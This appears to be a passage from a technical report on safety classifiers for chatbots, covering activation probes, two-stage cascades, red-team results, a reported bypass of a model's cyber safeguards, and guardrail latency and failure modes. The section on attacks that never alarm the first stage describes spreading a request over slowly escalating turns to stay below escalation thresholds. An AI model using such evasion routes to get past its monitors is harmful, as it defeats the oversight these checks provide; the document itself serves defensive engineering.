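wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where the sum covers all the positions in the exchange. The constant τ, which they set to 1, determines how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores.

Suppose an exchange has averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions. If its label is "harmful", the usual penalties are 4.02, 4.02 and 0.05, which average 2.70. Weighting them by 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998 reduces the overall penalty to 0.06, so the probe can leave the harmless beginning unflagged with almost no penalty. If the label is "harmless", the high score at the end is a mistake, and the weighting raises the penalty from 1.03 to 3.04. This larger penalty suits a check on a streaming reply, where a single alarm stops everything that follows.

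The moving average covers too few tokens to add up suspicion over several turns, so the probe can use evidence from earlier turns only if the activations already contain it. They can contain it because the main model relates each new token to the whole conversation. A probe is therefore a stateful check that doesn't have to reread the transcript or keep a separate record of risk. The model and the probe's training determine whether a weighted sum can pick out the relevant evidence.

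### The 2025 forerunner

Anthropic had already tested the idea on prompts. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained several lightweight detectors on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons, and compared them with separate classifiers of different sizes. The table shows the computation each method uses as a share of the main model's. The figures for detectors that reuse the main model's computation are partly illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design secret.

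| Detector | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | below a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average, highest value counts | 0.1% | between classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | about the same as the moving average |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25% | about that of a classifier costing 25% |

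The first probe did badly because harmless text in a long prompt diluted the signal. The second probe computes the same kind of score for each token but keeps the highest moving average of those scores, so a short harmful passage can still raise an alarm.

Using either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade cut computation more than tenfold without much loss of accuracy. Some cascades did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone. Cunningham and colleagues think this is because the two stages made different errors, so the first stage cleared many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged.

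None of the attacks in the 2025 test targeted these detectors. The human attackers had worked against other models and had no access to the probes. According to the study, a cascade may give attackers a new way to evade detection, because a prompt that the weak first stage wrongly clears never reaches the strong one.

### The production system

To test the later probe, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges by human testers whose work had not been used in training. They set each detector to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, fewer than the first stage of the earlier cascade and almost as few as the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

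Combining the probe with Haiku 4.5 worked better than using either alone or combining two separate text classifiers. The scores of the probe and Haiku 4.5 agreed less closely than those of the two text classifiers, so the probe and Haiku 4.5 could correct more of each other's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and Haiku 4.5.

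In the production system, the probe monitors every exchange while the main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes its reply. If the probe's score crosses a threshold, the service sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier and combines the two scores:

z = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier).

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3. The combined score is −0.25, or a 44% probability of harm. The classifier's score can reverse the probe's result, but only if it is strong enough in the opposite direction.

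From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, in which a classifier runs on live traffic without acting on its decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 escalated exchanges.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Share of production queries refused or flagged |
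|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of text classifiers | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the earlier cascade. The formula predicts this well. If 27.8 units cover 0.433 second-stage checks per exchange, a full check takes about 64 units. With 5.5% of exchanges escalated and a first stage that uses almost no compute, the total should be 3.5 units, which matches the reported figure. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% of the main model's when the system protects Claude Opus 4.

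Most of the drop in flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues report, from 0.38% for the original system Anthropic described in 2025 to 0.05%, cannot be due to the probe. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and both the exchange classifier and the first cascade refused less than the production system. The main models and the periods also differed. The 0.05% is the share of *all* queries flagged, rightly or wrongly. It is therefore not quite a refusal rate on harmless queries, as Anthropic presents it, or a false positive rate, as the United Nations University's summary *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’* calls it, though the difference is small if attacks are very rare.

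Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. No strategy got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. One success is too few to tell whether the system is more robust than the first cascade. At the first cascade's rate, testers would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about half the time.

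Anthropic built the system, organised these tests and decided what counted as a serious breach. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and were designed to find strategies that worked on many questions. The results do not separate attacks spread over several turns from single prompts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that outside testers from the US and UK governments found a range of vulnerabilities in earlier versions of its classifiers, both before and after deployment.

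Customers who use a closed model through an API do not get its activations, so they cannot use a probe. As UNU points out, they can still build a cascade from separate classifiers. Its first stage has to read the text itself, so the saving will be closer to that of Anthropic's first cascade than to 40-fold. An operator who runs an open model can train a probe, but will need to retrain it after changing the model.

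### Google's test on multi-turn attacks

The clearest evidence on conversations comes from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The Google DeepMind team trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their multi-turn attacks were artificial conversations that began innocently and became openly malicious. The harmless conversations developed similarly but never turned malicious. All the detectors classified only the input, not the model's reply.

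| Detector | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Simple probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Google's selected probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as classifier | 16.0% | 20.9% | 13.1% |

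Averaging over the whole conversation again diluted the signal, while taking the highest moving average made the simple probe flag three-quarters of the harmless conversations. As a compromise, the selected probe transforms the activations with a small neural network, takes a weighted average of the results over each window of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. Its miss rate was still three times as high for multi-turn attacks as for short ones, even though it was trained on both.

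The false positive rates for conversations are all multiples of 1/61, so that part of the test probably contained only 61 conversations. The selected probe would then have raised 7 false alarms and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with each language model. Their cascade uses two thresholds, as GuardChain does. The probe allows prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores and escalates the rest to the language model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The best result came from escalating about 8% of prompts. These improvements are uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The error measure also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a low error depends mainly on avoiding false alarms.

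Kramár and colleagues do not give the cascade's recall on multi-turn attacks. It could be higher than the probe's, because an operator can set the escalation threshold well below the one in the table. But the cascade will miss any attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless. They also report that their methods do not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Google has nevertheless used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini products.

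### Later versions and a bypass

Anthropic has since extended its design to cyberattacks. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a classifier. The system uses both results to decide whether to block a request. If it does, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

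In a test where agents tried to exploit known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. That may be soon enough if the agent has only explored the code by then, but not if it already has a working exploit. The agents had no reason to disguise their purpose, so the test shows how well the system detects open attacks over many turns but provides little evidence about hidden ones.

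Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that soon after the model's release on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for all users until 1 July. Anthropic says that weaker models could do the same work and that the bypass affected only one borderline type of request, but it does not say which stage failed.

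Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic faced the same trade-off in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, then retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions.

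For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for cyber requests, though with fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic says it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less severe ones.

### Attacks that never alarm the first stage

A slow attack is well suited to getting past a cascade. If the first stage scores each turn separately and escalates at 0.5, eight turns whose scores rise from 0.05 to 0.40 never reach the second stage, even if that stage would have recognised the attack from the full transcript.

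A high escalation rate offers some protection by chance, even when an attacker's turns look as harmless as anyone else's. A first stage that escalates 10% of turns at random would escalate at least one turn in 57% of eight-turn attacks (1 − 0.9⁸), and one that escalates 5.5% would do so in 36%. However, scores are not random, and an attacker who uses bland wording can score lower than the average user. Escalating the second turn is also of little use if the conversation becomes harmful at the seventh.

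A better remedy is to escalate based on a running record as well as on single scores. Over the same eight turns, a CUSUM total rises steadily and could trigger the second stage. Using such a total, SafeDream flagged 7.9% of harmless conversations, which is far too many to refuse but a reasonable share to check more closely.

The operator can estimate how many attacks the first stage misses by running the second stage on a random sample of the conversations it did not escalate. This can happen after the conversations end, so it adds no delay. Without this check, the operator knows only about attacks in conversations that the first stage escalated, so a first stage that misses many attacks can appear to work well.

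Suppose the first stage escalates 10% of the example service's conversations, including 90% of the attacks. In 10 million conversations there are 10,000 attacks, so the first stage escalates 9,000 and misses 1,000. A 1% sample of the 9 million conversations it did not escalate contains 90,000 conversations, including about 10 missed attacks. Multiplying those 10 by 100 gives an estimate of 1,000 missed attacks, so the estimated r₁ is 9,000 ÷ 10,000, or 90%.

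The estimate is rough because it depends on so few attacks. If the operator finds exactly 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 18, which puts r₁ between 83% and 95%. To reduce the uncertainty in the number of missed attacks to about 20% either way, the operator would need to find around 100 of them, which would take a sample of 900,000 conversations. Sampling 1% of conversations at peak load, it would take more than nine days to collect that many. Reading the sampled conversations once in full takes little computation, only about 30 tokens per conversation when averaged over all conversations.

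People still have to confirm what the second stage flags. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the 90,000 sampled conversations, it produces 90 false alarms alongside the 10 attacks. Counting all 100 as attacks would make the first stage appear to miss ten times as many attacks as it does.

If most missed attacks score just below the escalation threshold, the operator can improve the estimate with the same effort by sampling conversations in that range more heavily, for example 10% of them and 0.1% of the rest. Each attack found in the first group then counts as 10 and each one in the second as 1,000. However, slow attacks may have some of the lowest scores, and finding a single one in the second group would add 1,000 to the estimate.

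Sampling measures missed attacks but prevents few of them. Even if the service immediately sent a random 1% of unescalated turns to the second stage, it would examine at least one turn in only about 8% of eight-turn attacks. Attacks that both stages miss are also not counted, so the estimate of r₁ is too favorable. Because the sampled conversations are already over, the operator can check them with a slower, more capable model than the live service could use, preferably one trained on different data from the second stage.

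## Keeping response times short at high request rates

A cascade reduces the average computation per check, but on a busy server a request may still spend much longer waiting in the queue than being classified. A check that takes 5 ms on an idle machine can take more than 100 ms at peak load with the same model and text.

### Where the milliseconds go

A latency budget divides the time an operator allows for a check among the steps of that check. The request travels over the network to the guardrail, which splits the text into tokens. The request then waits for a free processor, the model computes a score, and the guardrail turns the score into a decision and sends it back.

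*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber sets such a budget for the agents its customers use. The company allows the guardrail a fixed share of the application's total response time, so 90% of calls to the guard model must finish within 100 ms. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet this limit because of time spent on the network and on the providers' servers, so Uber runs an open model on its own machines.

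Suppose the target for the example service is to finish 99% of checks within 100 ms. If the network takes 5 ms, tokenising 2 ms and the decision 1 ms, 92 ms remain for queueing and computation. This looks like more than enough for a classifier that takes 5 ms.

The 5 ms typically comes from a single-request benchmark, which waits for each answer before sending the next text, so the figure includes no queueing time. Timing the components separately can also hide slow cases. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a total of 37.97 ms for the two models in one version of its guardrail, measured one request at a time. The complete pipeline had a median of 40.85 ms, close to that total, but a p99 of 325.80 ms.

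### How the queue grows

A simple formula gives a rough idea of the delay under load. If a machine can complete m checks a second and receives l, the mean time from arrival to answer is

1/(m − l),

and the p99 is about 4.6/(m − l), because the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. Both include the computation itself.

At 5 ms per check, m is 200. If ten machines share the example service's 1,000 turns a second, each receives 100, so the mean response time is 1/100 of a second, or 10 ms. With fewer machines, it rises slowly at first and then very quickly.

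| Machines | Share of time busy | Mean | p99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10 ms | 46 ms |
| 8 | 63% | 13 ms | 61 ms |
| 7 | 71% | 18 ms | 81 ms |
| 6 | 83% | 30 ms | 138 ms |
| 5 | 100% | no limit | no limit |

The service needs at least seven machines to meet the 92 ms limit. With five, it could keep up only if turns arrived at perfectly regular intervals, because the machines would have no spare time to clear a backlog.

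Spare capacity also protects against traffic increases and machine failures. If traffic rises by 10%, the mean goes from 10 to 11 ms with ten machines but from 30 to 60 ms with six. If one of the six fails, the queue grows until traffic falls or the service starts rejecting requests.

The formula assumes that turns arrive independently at a steady average rate and that each goes to a machine chosen at random. Each machine handles one check at a time, in order of arrival. The time per check averages 5 ms and follows an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few much longer ones.

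Real delays can be shorter or longer than the formula predicts. If every check took exactly 5 ms, the time spent waiting would halve, and the mean with six machines would be 17.5 ms instead of 30 ms. A single queue for all six would help even more, cutting the mean to about 8 ms and the p99 to about 31 ms, because no turn would wait while another machine stood idle. But a guardrail that relies on a prefix cache cannot fully benefit from a shared queue, because it works best when each turn goes to the machine that holds the conversation. Bursts of traffic, such as many users returning after an outage, make delays longer.

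### Checking many texts at once

A graphics processor (GPU) can check many texts in parallel. Arithmetic rarely limits the speed of a small model checking a single text. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) found that even on ordinary CPUs, memory access and software overhead slowed small classifiers more than arithmetic did. A GPU has far more arithmetic capacity than a CPU, so it can check 16 texts together in much less than 16 times as long as it takes to check one.

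Dynamic batching makes use of this. The server holds requests until a batch is full or a time limit passes, then processes them together. Suppose a GPU checks one turn in 5 ms and a batch of 16 in 12 ms. Batching raises its capacity from 200 turns a second to 1,333, enough to handle all of the example service's peak traffic. At peak, a batch takes about 16 ms to fill, so a turn waits an average of 8 ms for the batch and 12 ms for the result, a total of 20 ms if the GPU is free.

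The queue formula no longer applies directly because m now depends on how full the batches are. As traffic grows, response times typically rise slowly until the batches are always full, then climb steeply. At low traffic, the time limit matters more. If 20 turns a second arrive and the limit is 50 ms, a turn waits the full 50 ms to share the GPU with one other turn on average. An operator with a budget of 100 ms would normally choose a limit of a few milliseconds.

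In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) measured how batching affects throughput and response time for their own 147-million-parameter encoder. When requests came one at a time, an A100 GPU took 20 ms for each and handled 51 a second. With batches of up to 64 requests and a time limit of 50 ms, it handled 193.6 a second, nearly four times as many, but the median response time rose to 480 ms and the 99th percentile to 900 ms.

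The time limit can explain only a small part of this increase. At 193.6 requests a second and roughly 480 ms each, about 93 requests were in progress at any moment. That is more than one full batch, so many must have waited for an earlier batch to finish. Minko and colleagues do not state how many clients sent requests at once or how long the texts were, but the test probably ran the GPU close to its limit. Delays at moderate load would be much shorter. Six such GPUs could handle the example service's peak, but they would run at 86% of the tested rate, so an operator would want more than six.

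The software that runs the model also made a large difference. With PyTorch, a common framework, the same model on the same GPU handled 148.2 requests a second with a p99 of 1,700 ms. The better figures came from TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running trained models efficiently. Both used 16-bit numbers, so the gain did not come from lower precision.

Batching works best with texts of similar length, because many programs pad every text to the length of the longest in the batch. If 15 turns of 400 tokens share a batch with one transcript of 3,200, the GPU processes 51,200 positions, of which 9,200 contain text. The server can group texts by length, or use software that packs them together without padding. Grouping can add to the wait when traffic is light, because texts of similar length arrive less often.

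A long conversation can also delay the short ones queued behind it. A classifier that reads 400 tokens in 5 ms needs at least 250 ms for a 50-turn transcript of 20,000 tokens if none of it is cached. In that time, a machine that receives 100 turns a second gets another 25. Sending long conversations to a separate queue with its own machines keeps them from delaying short ones, though people in long conversations still have to wait.

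Uber avoids the problem by capping the guard model's input at 4,096 tokens. The system rejects longer inputs, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before they use any GPU time. The cap is reasonable for a guardrail that checks individual requests and replies, as Uber's does. But if a guardrail received the example service's full transcript, even an ordinary conversation would exceed the cap by its eleventh turn.

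### One pass or one token at a time

An encoder reads the text once and returns a score. A generative guard also reads the text, but then writes its verdict token by token, and each new token requires another pass through the model. The time is roughly

reading time + number of tokens written × time per token.

A model with 8 billion parameters has 16 GB of weights at 16-bit precision. A GPU that reads 2,000 GB a second from memory therefore needs at least 8 ms per token. A verdict of 5 tokens takes at least 40 ms, and an explanation of 100 tokens takes at least 800 ms. Batching raises capacity by letting several requests share each pass, but the model still writes each response one token at a time.

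Lower numerical precision reduces the time per token. With 8-bit weights, the GPU reads only 8 GB, so the minimum falls to 4 ms. But rounding changes the scores slightly, so the operator has to test the threshold again. Uber's guard model uses 8-bit numbers, but Pal and colleagues do not report how much of its speed comes from this.

A generative guard can be fast. In single-request tests by Minko and colleagues, YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion parameters, took 51 ms, while WildGuard, with 7 billion, took 744 ms. A likely reason is that WildGuard generates more tokens. The researchers' own encoder took 20 ms.

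*JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) compares several encoders with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model instructed to act as a guardrail. The table shows the results for Raudra, the encoder Datta and Rajasekar consider their best overall.

| Test collection | Average time, Raudra | Average time, GPT-4o | Accuracy, Raudra | Accuracy, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavelinBench | 38.5 ms | 801 ms | 96.2% | 91.3% |
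| ToxicChat | 20.8 ms | 1,063 ms | 98.8% | 95.3% |
| BIPIA | 23.4 ms | 990 ms | 82.4% | 41.6% |
| ImprovedLLM | 18.7 ms | 1,155 ms | 99.0% | 52.7% |
| Average of five others | 23.9 ms | 1,022 ms | 92.8% | 97.1% |

Raudra was 21 to 62 times as fast as GPT-4o and usually more accurate. But Datta and Rajasekar work for Javelin, a company that sells AI security products, and JavelinBench is their own collection. They gave GPT-4o short instructions to save time and did not try to improve them, so its accuracy could probably be higher. GPT-4o's times also include network delay and any queueing on its provider's servers.

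Small differences in response time between the encoders are unreliable. On JavelinBench, an encoder with a second classifier took 16 ms, while the same type of encoder with a simple final layer took 38 ms. The second classifier adds computation, so it cannot explain the faster time, and the test conditions probably varied. Datta and Rajasekar report only average times and give no results under concurrent load. Their figures therefore support a large speed advantage for encoders but do not show how many machines a service would need.

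*Opir* (2026) compares encoders and generative guards on 12 safety test sets, using the F1 score averaged over the safe and unsafe classes. Its largest encoder averaged 0.80 and the best generative guard 0.81. The encoder's training data included parts of two of the collections used for testing, which probably raised its score. The smallest encoder, built on a model with 32 million parameters, averaged 0.62, so an operator can lose much accuracy by choosing the smallest model.

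OpenAI's guardrails library takes the generative approach. According to OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, it uses a language model to judge the conversation and return a verdict with a confidence score. The model can also write out its reasoning, but this is off by default. In OpenAI's tests, turning it off cut median latency by an average of 40% (18% to 67% depending on the model) without making detection worse.

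Even so, the check is slow. OpenAI reports a median latency of 1,538 ms for the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, and 7,370 ms for GPT-5. It does not say whether the models wrote out their reasoning in this test. If the default check ran alongside the main model in the example service, the user would still wait about 1.1 seconds longer for the first token. GPT-4.1 took nearly twice as long as GPT-4.1 mini but detected attacks much better, with an AUC of 0.999 compared with 0.928.

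*Protect* (2025) describes a guard that writes its label first and its explanation afterwards. The median time to the label was 65 ms for text, and the application can act on the label while the guard writes the explanation. Reviewers therefore get an explanation without the user having to wait for it, but the reasoning in it cannot improve the label. Writing the explanation also takes GPU time away from other checks, so the service needs more machines than it would if the guard wrote only labels.

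### What load tests show

Uber's guard model writes a single token, "allow" or "block". It has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. In a comparison by Pal and colleagues, its median response time was 95 ms, compared with 170 ms for a conventional model with 8 billion parameters. About 93% of the input is the same instructions and policy text each time, so a prefix cache avoids most of the input processing.

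Pal and colleagues then tested the model on one accelerator at 5 to 50 requests a second. The median response time rose only from 19 to 25 ms and the p99 from 77 to 104 ms, excluding network and application time. With times like these, a machine that handled one request at a time could not have kept up with 50 a second, so sharing the accelerator among requests clearly helped. Pal and colleagues do not explain why these medians are so much lower than the 95 ms in the model comparison. At 50 requests a second per accelerator, the example service would need 20 accelerators to check every turn once and 40 to check prompts and replies separately.

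The result also shows why a service should not rely on processor use alone to decide when to add machines. The p99 passed 100 ms at 30 requests a second, but the accelerator never exceeded 65% utilisation, so a rule that adds a machine at 80% would not have been triggered. Queue delay is a better signal because it measures how long requests wait. For example, the service could add a machine whenever the average wait stays above 10 ms for half a minute. Loading a large model onto a new machine can take minutes, so the service still needs spare capacity to handle requests in the meantime.

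Adding machines would not have removed most of the slow cases in Uber's test. The p99 latency was already 77 ms at 5 requests a second, when there can have been little queueing. Long inputs or missing cache entries are more likely causes.

In a cascade, the second stage can account for nearly all of the slow cases. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial guardrail by its maker, reports a median response time of 53 ms, a 90th percentile of 60 ms and a 99th percentile of 612 ms. The 99th percentile is so much higher because about 10% of requests need a second analysis. The evaluation measured response times at different levels of concurrency, but it left out bursts of traffic and the time to start new machines, both of which would make the slow cases slower.

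The second stage can also limit the capacity of the whole service. *BACGUARD* (2026) tests a guard that blocks users from data they have no right to see. The guard is a cascade, with fast rules for most requests and a language model for the rest, though it does not classify chats. In a test with 300 concurrent requests, 10% went to the language model. Median latency was 27.7 ms, but p99 latency was nearly 2 seconds, and throughput fell from 232 requests a second without the guard to 42 with it. If the slow requests took 2 seconds each and the others 28 ms, the slow requests accounted for almost 90% of the total time. Separate queues and machines for the two branches would at least keep the fast requests from waiting behind the slow ones.

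These tests differ too much in hardware, load and text length to rank the systems. They also provide little evidence about conversations. Pal and colleagues did not evaluate multi-turn attacks, and Minko and colleagues trained their encoder on texts of at most 384 tokens, which is shorter than one turn in the example service. A guardrail that rereads the transcript would process longer inputs, so its delays would probably start to rise at a lower request rate.

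### Several checks, several chances to be slow

A service may run several checks on the same turn, for example for jailbreaks, personal data and hate speech. If they run one after another, their times add up. If they run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest. With five parallel checks and independent delays, the chance that at least one falls in its slowest 1% is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

With five checks per turn, each check would have to meet the time limit 99.8% of the time to keep 99% of turns free of delays. Over an eight-turn conversation, the chance of at least one check from the slowest 1% is 7.7% with one check per turn and 33% with five. These figures assume that delays are independent. Delays with a common cause, such as a network fault or a very long transcript, tend to occur together and affect fewer turns.

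Average latency does not reveal this problem. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) runs three detectors in parallel and emphasises an average latency of 47 ms. If the detectors' delays were independent, about 3% of requests would include at least one response from a detector's slowest 1%. The system also cuts each text to 64 tokens, less than a sixth of a turn in the example service, so the 47 ms average is a poor guide to latency on longer messages.

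Splitting a long text creates the same difficulty. Datta and Rajasekar suggest dividing long prompts into sections and checking each one, because classifiers can overlook harmful passages in the middle. At 24 ms per section, checking eight sections in sequence takes 192 ms. Checking them in parallel usually takes about 24 ms, but 7.7% of texts would have at least one slow section. Splitting can also miss an attack whose parts fall into different sections.

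Hedged requests reduce the delay caused by a slow machine. If the first machine has not answered after a set time, the service sends a copy of the request to a second machine, uses whichever answer arrives first and cancels the other request. The wait is often set to the 95th percentile of response times, so only about 5% of requests need a copy. In a Google test that retrieved 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending a copy after 10 ms cut the 99.9th-percentile response time from 1,800 ms to 74 ms and added only 2% more requests.

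A guardrail may benefit less from hedging, which sends a copy of a slow request to a second machine. Hedging helps when the first machine causes the delay, but a long transcript is slow to process on any machine. The second machine may also lack the conversation's prefix cache and have to reprocess the whole transcript. Cancelling a request saves little computation once it is part of a running batch.

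Hedging can also make an overload worse. In the queueing example with ten machines, the 95th percentile is 30 ms, so the service would copy any request unanswered after that time. If four machines then failed, 37% of requests to the remaining six would take longer than 30 ms. Copying all of these would raise the total from 1,000 to about 1,370 requests a second, more than the 1,200 that six machines can handle. The queue would grow, more requests would take longer than 30 ms, and the service would send more copies. An operator can prevent this by limiting copies to a small share of traffic and switching them off when queues are long.

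## Timeouts, overload and lost conversation state

The application may have to decide how to handle a turn without a verdict from the guardrail if queues grow too long, or if the guardrail crashes or loses its network connection. A stateful guardrail can also fail by losing its record of the conversation, even if it still returns scores on time.

### Failing open and failing closed

A guardrail fails open if a turn without a verdict goes ahead, and fails closed if the turn is stopped. Suppose 0.1% of checks in the example service time out at peak, or take longer than the application allows. That is one turn a second, or 3,600 an hour. If the service fails open, those turns go unscreened. If it fails closed, the users get errors even though nearly all their messages are harmless, and many will send them again.

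On these numbers, failing open seems to add few missed attacks. At peak, about 450 attack conversations end every hour, and a guardrail with 90.8% recall misses 41 of them even without timeouts. If each attack has one decisive turn and timeouts occur at random, failing open lets through about one more attack every two and a half hours.

Timeouts are rarely random, though. The recall of a guardrail that fails open is

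R = r(1 − u),

where r is its recall when it returns a verdict and u is the share of *attacks* whose decisive turn goes unscreened. Long texts take longer to check, so u may be much higher than the timeout rate for ordinary traffic. If half the checks on attacks timed out, recall would fall from 90.8% to 45.4%. The overall timeout rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.15%, because so few conversations are attacks. Anyone who treated that rate purely as an availability figure would see nothing wrong.

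Timeouts also cluster. A monthly timeout rate of 0.1% could come from a single 43-minute outage. If the guardrail is down for ten minutes at peak and fails open, 600,000 turns go unscreened, and about 75 attack conversations finish without any check at the end. If it fails closed, the chatbot refuses all 600,000 turns, so anyone able to overload the guardrail can shut down the chatbot.

The operator can fail closed for an agent's irreversible actions and fail open for the rest. A chatbot can keep answering but lose access to its tools until the guardrail recovers. A missing verdict on a prompt matters less if another check screens the reply before the user sees it, provided the two checks don't depend on the same overloaded machines.

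### What products do when no verdict arrives

Some widely used products fail open. For example, Google Cloud's Model Armor can screen prompts and replies for Google's Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening and continues with the request if Model Armor is missing from the region, is temporarily unreachable or returns an error. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened text, but gives no rate. Setup mistakes are more visible because a request fails if its region lacks the screening template the operator specified, and blocking mode still reports permission and quota problems.

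Azure also completes requests without filtering when its content filter is down or cannot finish in time, according to Microsoft's *Content filter* in November 2025. The filter includes optional classifiers for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in documents. An unfiltered response carries the usual success code, and the only sign of the problem is an error entry among the filter results. Microsoft's *Content filtering* advises developers to check for this entry, since an application that looks only for blocked replies would count the unscreened one as clean. For Google's service, Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* similarly advises logging skipped checks separately from clean results, because a normal reply does not prove that it was screened.

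The same detector can fail open in one product and closed in another. LiteLLM, a gateway between applications and models, can also call Model Armor. According to LiteLLM's *Model Armor*, the gateway by default blocks a request if Model Armor returns an error while scanning an attachment. It also blocks attachments that arrive only as links, since it has no content to scan. This is safer, but it will block some harmless files. The security company Mend lets the developer choose. According to its *Error handling*, the default is to continue and mark the check as failed, while a strict setting raises an error so that the application can stop.

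NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source library, can check a prompt while the main model generates its reply. If the model finishes first, the library holds the complete reply until the check finishes, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration*, so a slow check delays the reply but doesn't let it through unchecked. NVIDIA describes what happens when either the check or the model finishes first, but not when the check fails or never returns.

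An operator can test how an application handles a guardrail failure by cutting off the guardrail in a test environment. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from a book on running large services, recommends testing both a component that is unavailable and one that accepts requests but never responds. The second case can do more damage because each unanswered request holds application resources until it times out.

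### Choosing the timeout

To set a timeout, Amazon's engineers usually start from an acceptable rate of false timeouts, according to the Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*. If the rate is 0.1%, they set the timeout at the response time that 99.9% of requests do not exceed. For a guardrail that fails open, this rate is also the share of turns the operator accepts leaving unscreened on a normal day.

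The expected rate of missing verdicts holds only while the service stays as fast as it was when the operator measured it. With ten machines at peak load, the queueing formula puts the example service's 99.9th-percentile latency at 69 ms. If four machines fail, 10% of checks take longer than 69 ms, and missing verdicts rise from one to 100 a second.

A request can also exceed a very short timeout for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The Amazon Builders' Library describes a system with a limit of about 20 ms that worked well except just after new software went live. New servers had to set up a secure connection on their first request, and the limit included that time. The team fixed this by opening the connections before sending the servers any traffic.

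A very long timeout can be worse. Google gives the example of an application that can handle 1,000 requests at once and receives 1,000 a second, each normally taking 100 ms. If 5% of them hang until a 100-second timeout, the hung requests alone would need five times the application's capacity, and about 80% of all requests fail. A chatbot that fails closed with such a timeout could stop responding to most users.

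### How retries turn a slowdown into an outage

Retrying after a missing verdict works well if the cause was a brief network fault, but if the guardrail service is overloaded, each retry adds to the load.

Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the callers send those again a second later. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, and in the next second it rejects 300. Retries take up more and more of its work, and it may eventually crash. Its traffic then moves to the remaining servers and overloads them too.

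Reducing traffic to its earlier level may not end the outage. In another example from Google, servers begin crashing at 11,000 requests a second. Even 9,000 would then be too many, because most servers would be down or restarting. If only a tenth were healthy, traffic would have to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service could recover.

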